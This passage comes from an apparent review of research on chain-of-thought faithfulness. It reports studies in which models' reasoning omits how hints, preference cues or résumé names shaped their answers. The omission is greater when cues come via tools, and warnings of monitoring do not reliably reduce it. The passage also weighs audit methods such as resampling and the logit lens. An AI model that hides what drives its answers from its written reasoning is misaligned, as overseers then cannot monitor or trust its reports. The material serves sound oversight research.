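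Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues about the user's views, for example on politics, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the view from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated the view. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

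Gema and colleagues counted any answer on the user's side as following the cue. There were only two sides, and 43–58% of the answers took the user's, so some of the agreement was probably coincidence. In those cases the model hadn't decided to follow the cue, so there was no such decision to record in its reasoning. This could lower the absolute rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the same text had different effects in different places.

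Evidence on the leading closed models comes mostly from their developers. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can complete far more tasks without any written reasoning. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its models, although the more powerful ones do better in its internal tests.

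### What an omission proves

If a hint changes the answer by more than chance would and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is not a complete list of what the answer depended on. So someone who checks a loan decision by searching the reasoning for "religion" could miss religion's influence. But the omission doesn't prove that the model had already chosen its answer before reasoning and that the reasoning had no effect on it.

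Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two possibilities with a pair of effects:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

p is the probability of the hinted answer, x and x_h are the prompts without and with the hint, and c and c_h are the reasoning texts the model writes for them. In the car example, where "used" takes the place of the hint, the direct effect is zero and the average indirect effect is 72 points. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with the professor hint and found an indirect effect on every task, even though they used only reasoning texts that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, which fits the idea that the model had already chosen an answer and wrote its reasoning to suit it.

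Macar and colleagues traced how the indirect effect builds up. They took 40 questions on which a professor hint worked and, for each one, a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the opening sentences of each text into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so a reader looking for one false statement might find nothing.

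The same happens with real decisions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the names on each résumé. The reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the names changed how often it contained certain judgements, such as that a candidate was overqualified. Across eight résumés, these differences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men on average. This figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the pasted sentences.

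Sampling more reasoning texts sometimes reveals a hint that a single text leaves out. When Gemma 3 4B gave the hinted answer in all 16 samples, at least one of them mentioned the professor about 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than deceptive. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. More samples did little to reveal metadata hints in the small models. The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

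A mention of the professor's view doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, because the model's reasoning can reject the view or mention it after reaching the same answer. Removing the hint and letting the model reason again tests the influence directly.

### Prefill, lenses and sampling with long reasoning

If an auditor prefills "yes, because" before the reasoning starts, the model explains an answer it might not have reached by reasoning. If the prefill comes after the reasoning, the model can paraphrase that reasoning and omit the same things.

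The logit lens has a similar problem at the last position, since the reasoning has often stated the answer by then. Earlier positions can also be read, but the texts that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens, which at 48 layers makes about 200,000 word lists per text. The lens can still reveal things the text omits. In reasoning that never mentioned the professor, Zaman and Srivastava found hint-related words among the top five readings, often near the word "answer", after words such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. They picked out the positions where such words appeared, so their result doesn't show how often the lens would reveal a hint to someone who wasn't looking for it.

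Sampling still measures the full effect of an input, as long as the model writes new reasoning after each edit. But one call no longer gives the overall probability of a yes. Even if the interface reports token probabilities, they apply only to the reasoning just written, so the auditor has to average over many reasoning texts. In the earlier example, testing ten fields for a ten-point shift took about 4,290 answers. At 4,208 tokens per answer instead of one, that comes to about 18 million tokens instead of about 4,290.

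Resampling every sentence takes even more computation. A typical text in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each means generating 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the full text on average, that is about 30 million tokens to analyse one reasoning text. Macar and colleagues call this computation the main limitation of their method and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.
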